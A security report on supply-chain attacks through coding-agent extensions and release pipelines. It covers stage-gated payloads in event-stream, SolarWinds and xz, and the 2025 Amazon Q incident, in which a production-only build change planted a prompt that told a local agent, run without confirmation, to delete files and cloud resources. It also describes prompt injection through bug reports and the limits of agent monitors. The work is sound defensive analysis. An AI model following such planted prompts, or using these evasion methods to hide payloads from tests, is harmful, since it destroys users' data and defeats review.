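# Security risks from AI coding-agent extensions and plugins in software release pipelines

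## How software is released and where coding agents sit in the process

A coding agent is a language model that does programming tasks using tools to read and edit files and run commands. It compiles the code it writes, reads the compiler's errors, corrects them and tries again, whereas an ordinary chatbot gives the programmer code to paste in. This became practical in the fall of 2025, according to *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026). Developers extend their agents and code editors with add-ons from public catalogues, and some also run agents inside the release pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into a published product.

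Both practices create more opportunities for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker alters something the victim already trusts, such as a library, build tool or add-on, and the victim's own machines fetch and run it. GitHub (2026), which hosts the source code of many such projects, warned in March 2026 that attackers had begun to target the automation that builds software as well as the software itself. These opportunities are easiest to see in a small project.

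### From a commit to an automatic update

An extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, is an add-on that runs in the editor with the permissions of the developer using it. One example is an extension that sorts the lines of a file. Its author writes it in TypeScript, keeps the source on GitHub and publishes it through the Visual Studio Marketplace, Microsoft's catalogue.

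Work starts on the developer's laptop, where the developer edits the source and records the change as a commit. The laptop also holds the developer's credentials, such as a GitHub key, cloud logins and perhaps a publishing token. Few checks apply to the code at this point. VS Code has a trust setting for project folders that controls whether code in them can run without explicit approval. Installed extensions are less restricted. According to VS Code's *Extension runtime security*, they have the same permissions as the editor, so they can read and write files, make network requests and start other programs.

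The author then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the commit into the project's main branch. A colleague reads the changed lines while GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, starts a workflow, a set of scripted jobs that run on a virtual machine. Strangers can also open pull requests from their own copies of the project, and the event that starts the workflow then determines which credentials are available to it. Under `pull_request`, a stranger's code runs without the repository's secrets or write permissions. Under `pull_request_target`, the workflow can have both, and a project that runs the stranger's code there exposes them. In June 2026, GitHub changed its standard checkout step so that it blocks fetching a stranger's code by default under the events that attackers most often exploit.

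After the merge, a build job downloads the extension's dependencies from npm, the JavaScript package registry, and compiles the TypeScript into JavaScript. Much of the code that runs in this job comes from third parties. Some npm packages include scripts that run during installation, which npm is turning off by default in version 12. The workflow also uses ready-made steps and often refers to them by a tag that can be moved to different code, so the same workflow file can run different code at different times. Pinning each dependency to an exact, reviewed version prevents this. GitHub acknowledges that pinning is hard to manage at scale and that these steps can bring in other steps that are hidden from view.

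The build machine may also hold secrets, GitHub's term for stored passwords and tokens. In March 2026 each secret belonged to a whole repository or organisation, and GitHub planned to bind it to a specific branch or workflow so that an unexpected workflow would not receive it. Build machines could also connect to any internet address, which made it easy to send out a stolen secret. A firewall for these machines is in technical preview and so far only logs traffic.

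Build jobs also share a cache, which stores downloaded packages and intermediate output so that later jobs don't have to fetch or make them again. GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that the service shares caches by branch, regardless of which job asks, and restores the files unchanged. An attacker can exploit this through cache poisoning, which means placing altered files in the cache for a later, more privileged job to use. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) describes the usual route. An outsider gets code to run in a weakly protected workflow, such as one that starts when somebody comments on an issue. That code writes to the main branch's cache, and a trusted workflow later restores the files and runs them where production secrets are present. Since June 2026, events that outsiders can trigger get only read access to that cache. Workflows that start on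 a push to the repository can still write to it, so a malicious dependency in an ordinary build could still reach later jobs.

Next, tests run the compiled code on sample inputs and compare the sorted lines with the expected ones. They check for the faults that the author thought of. This step needs no publishing credential.

Packaging turns source code into the artefact, the file that users receive. For a VS Code extension, this is a .vsix bundle built by a command-line tool called vsce. Visual Studio Code's *Publishing Extensions* explains that if an extension has a pre-publish script, vsce runs it every time it packages the extension. Code in that script may therefore never run during ordinary tests. The guide also describes leaving out files that users don't need, including the TypeScript source. A user who opens the bundle finds generated JavaScript, not the code that a colleague reviewed.

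The pipeline needs a credential to publish. The older method is a personal access token, a password-like string that the author creates once and stores. MongoDB's extension team, for example, keeps one in GitHub's secrets and replaces it yearly, according to *Renew VSCode automated publishing token (PAT) by June 6, 2027*. The older publishing guide told authors to make the token valid for every organisation they could access on Azure DevOps, the Microsoft service behind the Marketplace. Microsoft considers such broad tokens a concentrated risk. It announced in *Retirement of Global Personal Access Tokens in Azure DevOps* (2025) that it will shut them off, though it has moved the date from December 1, 2026 to January 27, 2027. GitHub's *Enhance publishing guide with Entra ID authentication*, a revision of the guide, recommends short-lived credentials from Microsoft's identity service instead.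 These leave no lasting token to steal, but malicious code inside the publishing job could still use them while the job runs. npm offers a stronger separation. Since May 2026, maintainers have been able to opt in to staged publishing, which holds a new version until a person approves it with a second authentication factor.

The Marketplace then scans every new version of the bundle with several antivirus engines, runs the extension in a sandbox (an isolated machine), and blocks packages that contain credentials. Security engineers manually review packages flagged by the sandbox or a later rescan. Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) reports that the company reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code in the first months of 2025 and removed 110. The Marketplace also signs the bundle, and VS Code checks the signature at installation. This check confirms that the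 installed file is the one the Marketplace published, but not that it matches the source on GitHub.

Some other editors, including Cursor and Windsurf, use a separate catalogue called Open VSX, according to a guide to publishing extensions by Classmethod, a Japanese IT company. In *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX*, the Eclipse Foundation announced plans to scan uploads to the catalogue and quarantine suspicious ones before publication.

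In the last step, VS Code automatically updates an extension to the highest version available. It asks users to confirm that they trust a publisher only the first time they install something from that publisher. A malicious update that passes the Marketplace's checks therefore reaches existing users without their having to approve it. If Microsoft later confirms that the extension is malicious, it can remove the extension from the Marketplace and make VS Code uninstall it.

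### Where coding agents act

In a developer's code editor, an agent reads the project, installs packages and runs commands. Vyskočil and colleagues point out that an agent on a personal laptop has the same access as its user, including access to login credentials. They doubt the common safeguard of asking the user to confirm each command, because they expect most developers to choose "allow all" eventually.

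Agents are now also used in the shared parts of the process. A project can use an agent to sort and label the bug reports in its issue tracker. GitHub offers agent-powered code review on pull requests, and it lets projects run Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, inside a build job with the job's built-in token.

All these agents may read text written by strangers, such as bug reports, pull requests and the documentation of dependencies. This exposes them to prompt injection, in which someone plants text that the agent follows as an instruction. The model receives both instructions and data as language, and nothing reliably stops it from treating data as instructions. A developer can tell the agent to ignore planted text, but Vyskočil and colleagues report that agents sometimes do not follow explicit instructions. A second agent that monitors the first may be vulnerable to the same attack.

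The damage an attacker can do through a coding agent depends on the agent's permissions. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) distinguishes prompt injection, which affects what a model decides, from execution security, which governs what happens when that decision reaches the operating system. An attacker who has injected a model gains nothing if the surrounding system refuses the action. An agent that can only label bug reports can at worst mislabel them, but if it can also run commands on a machine that writes to the release job's cache, an attacker could use a bug report to reach the publishing token.

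### What the add-ons can execute

Add-ons extend an agent's reach further, through varying mixes of program code and written instructions.

| Add-on | What it can execute | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Extension: an add-on in a code editor | Anything the editor itself can do | In Microsoft's Marketplace, automated scans cover every version and engineers examine flagged packages |
| Plugin: a package for a coding agent that can bundle skills, hooks, commands and tool servers | Whatever its parts can execute | No common rule; practice depends on the catalogue |
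| Skill: a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, for a particular kind of task | Its scripts, and any command its instructions lead the agent to run | The major community marketplaces require no security review |
| Hook: a command that an agent or editor runs automatically at a set event, such as the start of a session | That command, without any decision by the model | Whoever reviews the project or plugin that contains it |
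| MCP server: a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol | Its own code, in some cases on the user's machine with the user's access | No mandatory review; users typically install it straight from a source repository |
| Instruction file: text that tells an agent how to behave in a project | Nothing by itself, though the agent may run commands because of it | Whoever reviews the project's code |

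*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares skills and MCP servers with ChatGPT Plugins, an earlier mechanism that OpenAI closed in April 2024 and that is unrelated to today's agent plugins despite the name. Review was stricter for ChatGPT Plugins, which went through automated and human checks before publication and ran their code on the provider's servers. A skill keeps its authority after the user approves it once. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full privileges under Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which now also offers isolation modes. Skills do not have to make a binding declaration of the access they need, so Li and colleagues argue that neither a user nor a scanner can tell whether a given sandbox is tight enough.

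An agent's configuration files include hooks, instruction files, permission settings and the declarations that start tool servers. A project's repository can contain these files, so a developer may acquire them by opening someone else's code. When Claude Code starts, it asks the user whether to trust the project. Rashidi confirmed two flaws, both since patched, that let a malicious project act before the user had answered. One allowed project code to run, and the other could leak data, including Anthropic API keys.

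### Stage-gated behaviour and other patterns of activation

Malicious code that runs every time is comparatively easy to catch, but attackers can make the payload, the part that does the harm, run only under certain conditions. These can depend on the machine, the user, the date, the command that started the run, or the files and credentials within reach. A project's tests can reveal the payload only if the conditions are met in at least one test run and some check observes the effect in that same run.

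Stage-gated behaviour runs only when the software detects a particular build or release stage. The software can recognise the stage from signs such as the job name, a setting for production builds or the presence of a publishing credential. Repeating tests at other stages does not expose this behaviour. If a payload fires only in the publishing job, 500 runs on pull requests will all miss it. By comparison, if it fired at random in one run out of a hundred, the probability of 500 independent runs all missing it would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is under 1%.

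A full rehearsal of the release may meet the condition that triggers the payload and still fail to reveal it. If the payload sends a credential to an outside server but leaves the package unchanged, someone has to inspect the network traffic to detect it. The payload can also activate at one stage and cause harm elsewhere. For example, a build script might add a malicious file only during production builds, and that file might then run unconditionally on every user's machine.

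Malicious code that is set to run at installation or loading almost always runs, so a single trial installation will expose it if someone observes what it does. Attackers accept this risk because such code spreads quickly, before anyone has had time to inspect it.

Other malicious code runs only on a set date or on a particular victim's machines, so it can stay inactive through a complete rehearsal of the release. Delaying an update helps only if the malicious behavior appears during the delay. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates, now waits until a routine release is three days old before proposing it, but a payload set to run the following month would still be inactive then.

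An attacker can replace clean code after review by moving a tag, altering a cache or publishing a new version. The reviewed version need not contain any payload or condition, so testing it more thoroughly cannot reveal what is in the code users run. An attacker can combine this with the other patterns, for instance by swapping in stage-gated code.

Projects rely on a small set of checks against all of these:

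- In code review, a person or an agent reads the proposed changes before they enter the main branch.
- Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.
- Static scanning searches the code for suspicious patterns without running it.
- A sandbox run executes the software on an isolated machine and records what it does.
- A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source and which build process produced an artefact.
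- Artefact comparison sets the published file against a second copy that someone has built independently from the reviewed source.

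## Three earlier attacks that ran only during release builds: event-stream, SolarWinds and xz

Attackers were secretly adding malicious code to software during builds years before developers began using coding agents. Three examples are event-stream, a JavaScript package that attackers used to get into a cryptocurrency wallet (2018); Orion, a network management product from SolarWinds (2020); and xz, a compression tool found on most Linux systems (2024).

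Some of these attacks had narrower conditions than others. The event-stream payload checked for the release build of one wallet. The xz backdoor checked for a build of a Debian or RPM package, the two main package formats on Linux. The attackers installed the SolarWinds implant on a server, where it acted on any compilation of Orion, whether or not SolarWinds meant to release the result.

### event-stream (2018)

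event-stream is a small library for handling streams of data. Its author, Dominic Tarr, had hundreds of other packages to look after and no longer used this one himself. In the late summer of 2018 a stranger with the username right9ctrl offered to help, and Tarr gave the newcomer write access to the repository and full publishing rights on npm. Grander and Tal (2018), in *A Post-Mortem of the Malicious event-stream backdoor*, counted 3,931 other packages that used event-stream.

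The attacker put the malicious code in a dependency of event-stream rather than in event-stream itself. After a few harmless commits, right9ctrl released version 3.3.6 on September 9, which added a dependency on flatmap-stream, a package that an account under another name had created a month earlier. At that point flatmap-stream was clean. A week later right9ctrl removed the dependency and released version 4.0.0, so anyone who read the newest source would not have seen it. However, many projects accepted any compatible update to version 3.3.5, so npm installed 3.3.6 for them. On October 5 a new version of flatmap-stream appeared, containing the payload. Because event-stream 3.3.6 accepted a range of flatmap-stream versions, new installations picked up the malicious one without further changes to event-stream.

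Reading flatmap-stream's source on GitHub would not have helped either. *The event-stream vulnerability*, from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, points out that npm did not require a published package to match its public source. The published package had extra code at the end of a minified file, which is compressed and very hard for people to read. According to *event-stream vulnerability explained*, by the software company Aha!, the package also contained an encrypted data file that was missing from GitHub. The attacker had made this file look like test data.

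*A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) reconstructed the conditions under which the malicious code ran. Whenever a program loaded flatmap-stream, the extra code tried to decrypt the data file, using the top-level project's description as the key. This worked only in Copay, a Bitcoin wallet made by the payments company BitPay. In any other project, the decryption failed and the code suppressed the error. Inside Copay, the decrypted code checked the name of the running build command and stopped unless the command was for an iOS, Android or desktop release build. Copay's developers used different commands for their internal test builds.

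If both conditions held, the code added malware to a file in a barcode library that Copay included in its app. It restored the original file when the build ended, after the altered copy was already in the app. The malware then ran on users' devices. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), it checked the wallet's balance and, if this exceeded 100 Bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash, sent the account data and private keys to the attacker's server. Copay first said it had released no affected builds, but later confirmed that versions 5.0.2 through 5.1.0 contained the malware.

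Ordinary tests were unlikely to catch this. The flatmap-stream package did what it advertised, so programs that used it worked. Internal test builds of Copay didn't use a build command that triggered the malware. A full rehearsal of the release would have put the malware into the app, but testers would have seen no theft unless they opened a wallet with a very large balance on the live Bitcoin network.

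Arvanitis and colleagues doubt that automated analysis would have done better. Encryption hid most of the payload from static scanning, and tools that observe running code would have had to run it under the conditions that triggered the attack. The researchers think a tight sandbox around each library could have worked, because flatmap-stream did not legitimately need file system access. They are less optimistic about version pinning, which could have delayed the malicious release, but Copay's developers might still have updated to it by hand.

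The attack came to light because the malicious code checked for Copay by attempting the decryption in every project where it ran. It used an outdated function that caused Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser, to print a warning. On October 29, the developer Jayden Seric reported the unexplained warning to the maintainers of nodemon, a programming tool that depended on event-stream. On November 20, another developer, Ayrton Sparling, traced it to what he suspected was an injection attack and alerted the event-stream project. npm removed the malicious versions on November 26. Nobody could tell from the encrypted file who the target was, so a user known as maths22 tried the descriptions of npm packages as keys until Copay's worked.

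Grander and Tal think the package would probably have gone unnoticed for a long time without the warning. By their count, users had downloaded it about 8 million times.

BitPay afterwards locked the versions of its dependencies and decided to update them only with major releases of the wallet, except for security patches. It usually leaves more than a month between an early test version and the public release. That delay alone might not have been enough here, since 46 days passed between the release of the malicious package and Sparling's report. BitPay also restricted which internet addresses its apps can contact, which makes it harder to send stolen keys out of a compromised app even if nobody has found the malware.

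### SolarWinds (2020)

The event-stream attacker only had to gain the trust of one volunteer, whereas the attackers who altered Orion had access inside SolarWinds, the company that made it. Large companies and US government agencies used Orion to manage their internal networks, so a backdoor in it could give the attackers access to many of those networks.

SolarWinds never established how the attackers first got in, but it considered three routes most likely: a previously unknown flaw in third-party software or a third-party device, password guessing, and deception such as targeted phishing. The attackers obtained credentials and studied the company's systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into an Orion build. Krebs on Security (2021) reports that SolarWinds sent customers an update containing this test code.

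The attackers then installed a program, or implant, on the build server. CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, analyses the implant in *SUNSPOT*. The implant started with the machine and checked every second whether Microsoft's build tool was running. When it found the tool, it read the tool's launch command to see whether the project was Orion. It then compared one of Orion's source files with the version the attackers had prepared for. If they matched, it saved a copy of the file and replaced the original with a version containing a backdoor, known as Sunburst, before the compiler read it. When the build tool had finished, the implant restored the original.

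CrowdStrike describes no further check for a release build, so test builds on that server would also have contained the backdoor. A developer who compiled the same source on an uninfected laptop would have got a clean program. SolarWinds is a looser example of stage-gated behaviour than event-stream, because the implant detected compilation in general and reached releases by running on the server that built them.

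It also means that SolarWinds may well have tested the backdoored product. Tests of whether Orion monitored a network correctly could still pass, because the attackers avoided disturbing anything a developer would notice. The implant compared source files to avoid inserting code into a version of Orion where it might break the build. The attackers also turned off compiler warnings for the lines they added. The backdoor started in the background, and the surrounding code caught any errors so that Orion could keep running.

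Code review could not have found the backdoor, because the attackers did not modify the source repository. SolarWinds signed the compiled product with the backdoor in it and shipped it in releases between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. The company later estimated that the attackers had used the backdoor to break into fewer than 100 of them.

SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* mentions two customer support cases from before the attack was discovered that, in hindsight, may have been related to it. SolarWinds investigated one of them with the customer and two outside security companies, but they did not find the cause. The attackers meanwhile removed their code from the build environment in June 2020, still undetected.

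FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, discovered the SolarWinds attack. In late November 2020 its staff looked into an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. The employee had not registered one. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that more than 100 employees worked on the investigation that followed. They exhausted nearly every other lead on how the intruders had entered before turning to one of FireEye's SolarWinds servers.

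The server was the earliest evidence of compromise, but the investigators could see nothing wrong with it. FireEye's specialists therefore decompiled the product, turning the compiled program back into something closer to readable source. The update contained over 18,000 files, more than 4,000 of them executable, and decompilation produced millions of lines of code, according to the interview in WGBH's *How a Cybersecurity Firm Uncovered the Massive Computer Hack* (2020). The analysts found the backdoor in that code, which most customers could not have done, and FireEye informed SolarWinds on December 12.

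SolarWinds has since redesigned its builds to compile its software in three separate environments with different user credentials and compare the results. An attacker would have to make the same change in all three undetected.

### xz (2024)

The xz attack combined a patient takeover of the project, like the one in event-stream, and a change to the build. Lasse Collin had maintained xz largely alone for years. In 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending useful patches. Other accounts complained about the project's slow pace and pressed Collin to share control. He eventually made Jia Tan a co-maintainer who could publish releases. No one has publicly identified the person or group behind the account.

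Linux distributions often build software from a release archive, a bundle of source files that the maintainers upload for each version, rather than directly from the repository. These archives normally include generated build scripts that the repository lacks, so a difference between the two doesn't look suspicious. Jia Tan exploited this by putting build instructions that were not in the repository into the archives for xz 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, released in February and March 2024.

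Jia Tan hid the rest of the backdoor in the public repository, in two binary files that appeared to be samples for testing how xz handles compressed data. Reviewers could see the new files but could not read their contents in any ordinary way. Only the instructions in the archive unpacked them.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, disclosed the attack on the oss-security mailing list on March 29, 2024. He reported that the instructions took effect only when building a Debian or RPM package for Linux on 64-bit Intel or AMD processors with the GNU compiler and linker. Someone who downloaded the archive and compiled it by hand would normally have got a clean copy. In a package build, the instructions extracted compiled code from the sample files and linked it into liblzma, the library that other programs use to read xz's format.

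The backdoor targeted the OpenSSH server, which administrators use to log in to Linux machines remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian and several other distributions had modified it in a way that loaded the library indirectly. This allowed the backdoor to interfere with how the server checked login keys. Other researchers later found that anyone holding the attacker's private key could run commands on an affected server without a valid login.

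xz's own tests could pass because the library still compressed and decompressed data correctly, and because the backdoor stayed inactive in programs other than the SSH server. Tests that developers ran from the repository did not include the extra build instructions at all. Still, the backdoor was not perfectly quiet. Version 5.6.0 caused crashes in some configurations and errors in Valgrind, a tool that checks programs for memory faults. Version 5.6.1 included changes meant to work around these problems, so the attacker was using bug reports to improve the backdoor.

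Freund found the backdoor while measuring the performance of a Debian development system. Failed SSH logins were using far more processor time than they should have. An attempt took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoored library, compared with 0.3 before. He traced the extra work to liblzma and remembered odd Valgrind errors from PostgreSQL tests some weeks earlier. When he published his findings, the affected versions had mostly reached only pre-release editions of Linux distributions, so few production servers were running them.

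### Where the reviewed source and the released product differed

In all three cases, a reviewer who read the public or internal repository would have missed malicious code that went into the product. For event-stream, that code was in the npm package. For xz, it was in the release archive, although much of the backdoor was in the repository in unreadable form. For SolarWinds Orion, it was among the source files only while the compiler was running.

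The location of the malicious change determines which comparison could have exposed the attack. Comparing the published flatmap-stream package with its repository would have revealed the added code. The same comparison would have revealed the altered build instructions in xz, though among many legitimate differences. At SolarWinds, the source files were clean before and after the build, so someone would have had to examine the compiled product or compare it with a second build made on an uninfected machine.

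A second build would have been much less useful against the event-stream and xz attacks. Any machine running Copay's release build with the same dependencies would have added the same malware, and any suitable machine packaging the same xz archive for Debian would have added the same backdoor. The two copies would have matched. Reproducible builds, which let independent parties produce identical artefacts from the same source, therefore depend on someone first establishing that the inputs are clean.

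None of the attacks was discovered by the product's own release tests. Automated tests of PostgreSQL had produced a symptom of the xz backdoor, but Freund understood it only after slow logins had made him suspicious. The clues in event-stream and xz were programming faults that a more careful attacker might have avoided. Aha! calls the outdated function in flatmap-stream a tiny mistake. The SolarWinds attackers left no comparable fault for customers to notice. FireEye had the skills to take the product apart, but found the backdoor only after the attackers had used it against FireEye itself. Similar attacks without such faults could still be undiscovered, so these three cases cannot show how often such attacks are found.

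The three attacks do show how long detection can take. The backdoor in xz was public for 34 days before Freund's disclosure, and the malicious flatmap-stream for 46 days before Sparling's report. At SolarWinds, almost ten months passed between the first insertion of Sunburst in February 2020 and FireEye's call in December. Dependabot's three-day wait would have been too short in every case.

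## The Amazon Q extension, July 2025: a malicious prompt added only to production builds

On July 17, 2025, Amazon released a version of its AI coding extension for VS Code that contained an instruction to wipe the user's computer and cloud account. An outsider had added it by changing the project's packaging script, and the change took effect only in production builds. The instruction did not work, and Amazon says it harmed no customers.

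Like the event-stream attacker, this one targeted the release build. But the payload was a prompt in English for a coding agent that might already be on the victim's machine, rather than a program to do the damage directly.

The Amazon Q Developer extension had more than 964,000 installations, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025). Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, develops it in a public GitHub repository that also holds the AWS Toolkit extension.

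### How the attacker got write access

404 Media broke the story on July 23 in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*. The attacker claimed to have submitted a pull request from an account with no existing access and to have received "admin credentials on a silver platter". Corey Quinn, who writes the newsletter Last Week in AWS, took this to mean that Amazon had merged a stranger's malicious pull request. But AWS later said that the attacker used the pull request to obtain a credential, then used the credential to commit code directly.

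The project ran every pull request through AWS CodeBuild, Amazon's build service, which built and tested the code. CodeBuild needs a GitHub token to fetch a project's code and set up automatic builds, and the token was in the build environment's memory. AWS (2025) explained in a bulletin that code in a pull request could dump that memory and extract the token.

What an attacker can do with the token depends on its permissions. Anyone can read a public repository, so a read-only token would have been of little use here. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token in the extension's build configuration was inappropriately scoped, and the attacker could commit code with it. Untrusted code therefore ran with access to a powerful credential, as it can under GitHub's `pull_request_target` event.

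The attacker also extracted the token for the AWS SDK for .NET, a library for programs that use Amazon's cloud. AWS has not reported any malicious code there.

### What the commit record shows

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, pieced the attack together in Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection*. He used GH Archive, a public log of GitHub activity that includes commit identifiers. On his own site, mbgsec (2025), he explains that anyone with a commit's identifier can still look up its code after its branch or tag is deleted. This let him read the malicious commits after the cleanup had begun.

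| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 13, 07:52 | An account named lkmanka58 opens an issue in the repository that calls Amazon Q deceptive and broken |
| July 13, 19:26 | A different account adds a harmless file, described as a stable backup, to the scripts folder |
| July 13, 19:41 | The project's automation account creates a tag named "stability" |
| July 13, 20:10 | lkmanka58 puts the malicious prompt into the backup file |
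| July 13, 20:30 | lkmanka58 changes the packaging script on the main branch so that it fetches that file |
| July 17, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0, which includes the changed script |
| July 18, 23:21 | A pull request removes the change |
| July 19, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |
| July 23, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes its story |

The malicious version was the newest one for about 31 and a half hours, which *AI coding tools exploded in 2025* (Lazzaro, 2025) rounds to two days. *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) dates the clean version to July 24, but the release record contradicts this. AWS had changed its guidelines for outside contributions by July 18, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant*, so it evidently knew that something was wrong five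 days before the public did.

AWS published its first bulletin on the evening of July 23, after the 404 Media story. By then, most users would have received version 1.85.0 automatically. Anyone who had turned off automatic updates, or who used a modified copy of the extension, had no warning. The attacker had wanted to see whether Amazon would admit what had happened, and McLaughlin, a reporter at The Information, concluded that AWS failed the test.

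The attacker made the packaging change look routine by giving it the same message as a genuine commit to a different part of the code. According to mbgsec, the two commits also had the same author date. The attacker made the change on Sunday, July 13, but the added lines were readable on the main branch for four days before the release. Anyone who read them, and not only the commit message, would have seen a script downloading a source file during production builds.

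The stolen token let the attacker skip the step where someone would normally do that reading. Matt Moore of the security company Chainguard told The Stack, a technology news site, that strong branch protections, mandatory signed commits or short-lived credentials might have made the attack impossible. A rule requiring review before any change to the main branch would at least have shown the script to a second person, provided the token could not override the rule.

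According to AWS, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported the weakness in CodeBuild, its build service. While investigating the report, AWS discovered that somebody had already used the weakness in the attack. No test or scan of the release had detected the attack.

### A swapped file and a local agent

The attacker committed the two parts of the attack separately. The first part added code to the packaging script. This code fetched the backup file from the "stability" tag and saved it as one of the extension's source files, but only if the project's stage variable, which specifies the type of build, was set to production.

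As a result, the malicious prompt never had to be on the main branch. Someone searching the source there would have found only the download step, which pointed to the project's own repository. A firewall that limited the build machine to trusted addresses would probably have let the request through, because the build needs GitHub anyway. The attacker could also have changed what the next release contained by moving the tag to another commit, without editing the main branch again.

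The second part was the swapped file, which became part of the extension and ran when VS Code started the extension. In the harmless version, one line ran a command that prints the current folder's name. The attacker replaced this with a command that started Amazon Q's separate command-line agent and passed it the prompt. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes the added function the same way.

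The prompt told the agent to delete the user's files, starting with the home directory, and to record the deletions in a local log. It also told the agent to look for AWS logins on the machine and use them to shut down servers, delete stored data and remove user accounts.

The attacker started the agent with two options that let it run commands without asking the user first. The documentation for Kiro, another AWS command-line agent, describes options with the same names. One lets the model use any tool without confirmation, and the other runs the agent without an interactive session.

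This design left little for a malware scanner to recognise. The attack relied on a text prompt and a command that launched one of Amazon's legitimate tools, and the extension contained no deletion program. The agent would have worked out the destructive commands on the user's machine. Microsoft's Marketplace scans extensions, but it still published version 1.84.0.

### Why tests of the development build could not see it

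A developer who built the extension for testing did not set the stage variable to production. The packaging script therefore skipped the download, the compiler used the ordinary source file, and the tests ran on a program without the malicious prompt.

The project's automation also kept publishing test bundles from the main branch, which people could install to try the latest changes. These bundles didn't contain the malicious prompt either, unless the job that built them used the production setting.

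To catch the malicious prompt, somebody would have had to build the production version and examine it. A check of the assistant's normal features might still have passed, but anyone logging the processes the extension started would have seen it launch a second agent as soon as the editor opened. Comparing the production bundle with a test bundle would have exposed the swapped file without running the extension.

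The condition would have caused tests to miss the payload, and Bargury writes that this was its purpose. He inferred this from the code, and the attacker has not publicly confirmed it. The inference is plausible because the attacker disguised the change in other ways. But the attacker may also have wanted to keep the download out of developers' everyday builds, where a failure could have drawn attention, or may have had no use for builds that never reach customers.

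### Whether the payload could have worked

AWS inspected the code and concluded that a syntax error had kept it from executing. NIST's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025) gives a more exact account, in which the injected code ran whenever the extension started but the error prevented it from successfully calling the command-line agent. *CodeBreach*, by the cloud security company Wiz, also reports that the payload ran on users' machines and failed because of a typo. The error was probably in the command that the code passed to the agent, because a syntax error in the extension's own source would normally have stopped the build.

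The attacker told 404 Media that the wiper was "designed to be defective" and was meant as a warning. AWS, the vulnerability record and Wiz all describe the payload as defective, but whether the attacker made it so on purpose is much harder to establish. The Stack considers the error likely intentional. According to iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running*, the attacker also pointed out that the same access would have allowed real wiping commands or a program that steals information. Someone who wanted to do harm therefore had better choices than a conspicuous prompt. However, an accidental typo would look the same in the code, and a person whose attack has failed has good reason to call the failure deliberate.

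Even a correct command could have wiped a machine only if the command-line agent was installed and logged in, and the model followed the prompt rather than refusing. Deleting cloud resources also required AWS credentials with enough permissions. The number of extension installations is therefore a poor estimate of how many users were at risk.

Quinn disputed Amazon's statement that no customer resources were affected. He argued that the company could not know this, because the prompt told the agent to log its deletions on the victim's own machine, where Amazon can't look. AWS later published its finding about the syntax error, which largely answers his objection, because AWS didn't need to inspect anyone's computer if the call to the agent could never succeed. But the finding covers only this payload, not anything else the attacker may have done with the stolen tokens.

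Amazon rated the vulnerability 5.1 out of 10, or medium severity. That rating reflects the broken code that users received, but the attacker could have used the same token and packaging change to send them malicious code that worked.

### What the reconstruction left unexplained

Bargury's first timeline could not explain how the packaging change had reached the main branch. AWS answered this with its disclosure of the stolen token, but several other gaps remained:

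- Nobody has published the pull request that took the token. The attacker dated it to the end of June, yet GH Archive contains no activity by lkmanka58 in the repository that month. The attacker may have used another account.
- The owner of the account that added the harmless backup file may have been a bystander. The same account made the genuine commit whose message the attacker copied, and Bargury wondered whether the attacker was using its work as cover.
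- It isn't clear who made the automation account create the "stability" tag. By the recorded times, the tag also existed 29 minutes before the prompt did, so somebody presumably moved it afterwards.
- The full reach of the attack is unknown. Bargury believed that the CodeBuild weakness affected more than the two repositories AWS named. Through The Stack, he asked AWS when the attacker had taken the tokens, what permissions they carried, and how long which repositories had been exposed.

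He also wanted to know what AWS had asked GitHub to delete. The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be removing pull requests and other traces of the attacker's activity from public view. The removals made it harder for outsiders to check AWS's account of the incident, though there can be good reasons to take down malicious code.

### AWS's remedies and a second way into CodeBuild

AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the malicious code and withdrew version 1.84.0. It told users to delete any remaining copies, including modified ones, and published the file's hash, a fingerprint that identifies it.

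AWS also made it harder for code in a CodeBuild job to dump the machine's memory. It acknowledged that this fix was limited because a build runs the contributor's code, which can reach whatever the build environment can reach. It strongly recommended that projects stop automatically building pull requests from untrusted contributors, and suggested, as one option, a filter that starts builds only for approved users. It also advised projects to remove write permissions from their tokens unless they needed them.

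Wiz examined these filters because of the Amazon Q attack. It found four AWS repositories that used them to protect builds of pull requests, and all four had the same mistake. Each filter listed the approved users' GitHub ID numbers but accepted any number that contained one of them. If 123456 were on the list, for example, the filter would also accept 991234567. GitHub assigns the numbers in sequence, so Wiz could predict when a suitable one would come up and register an account that received it.

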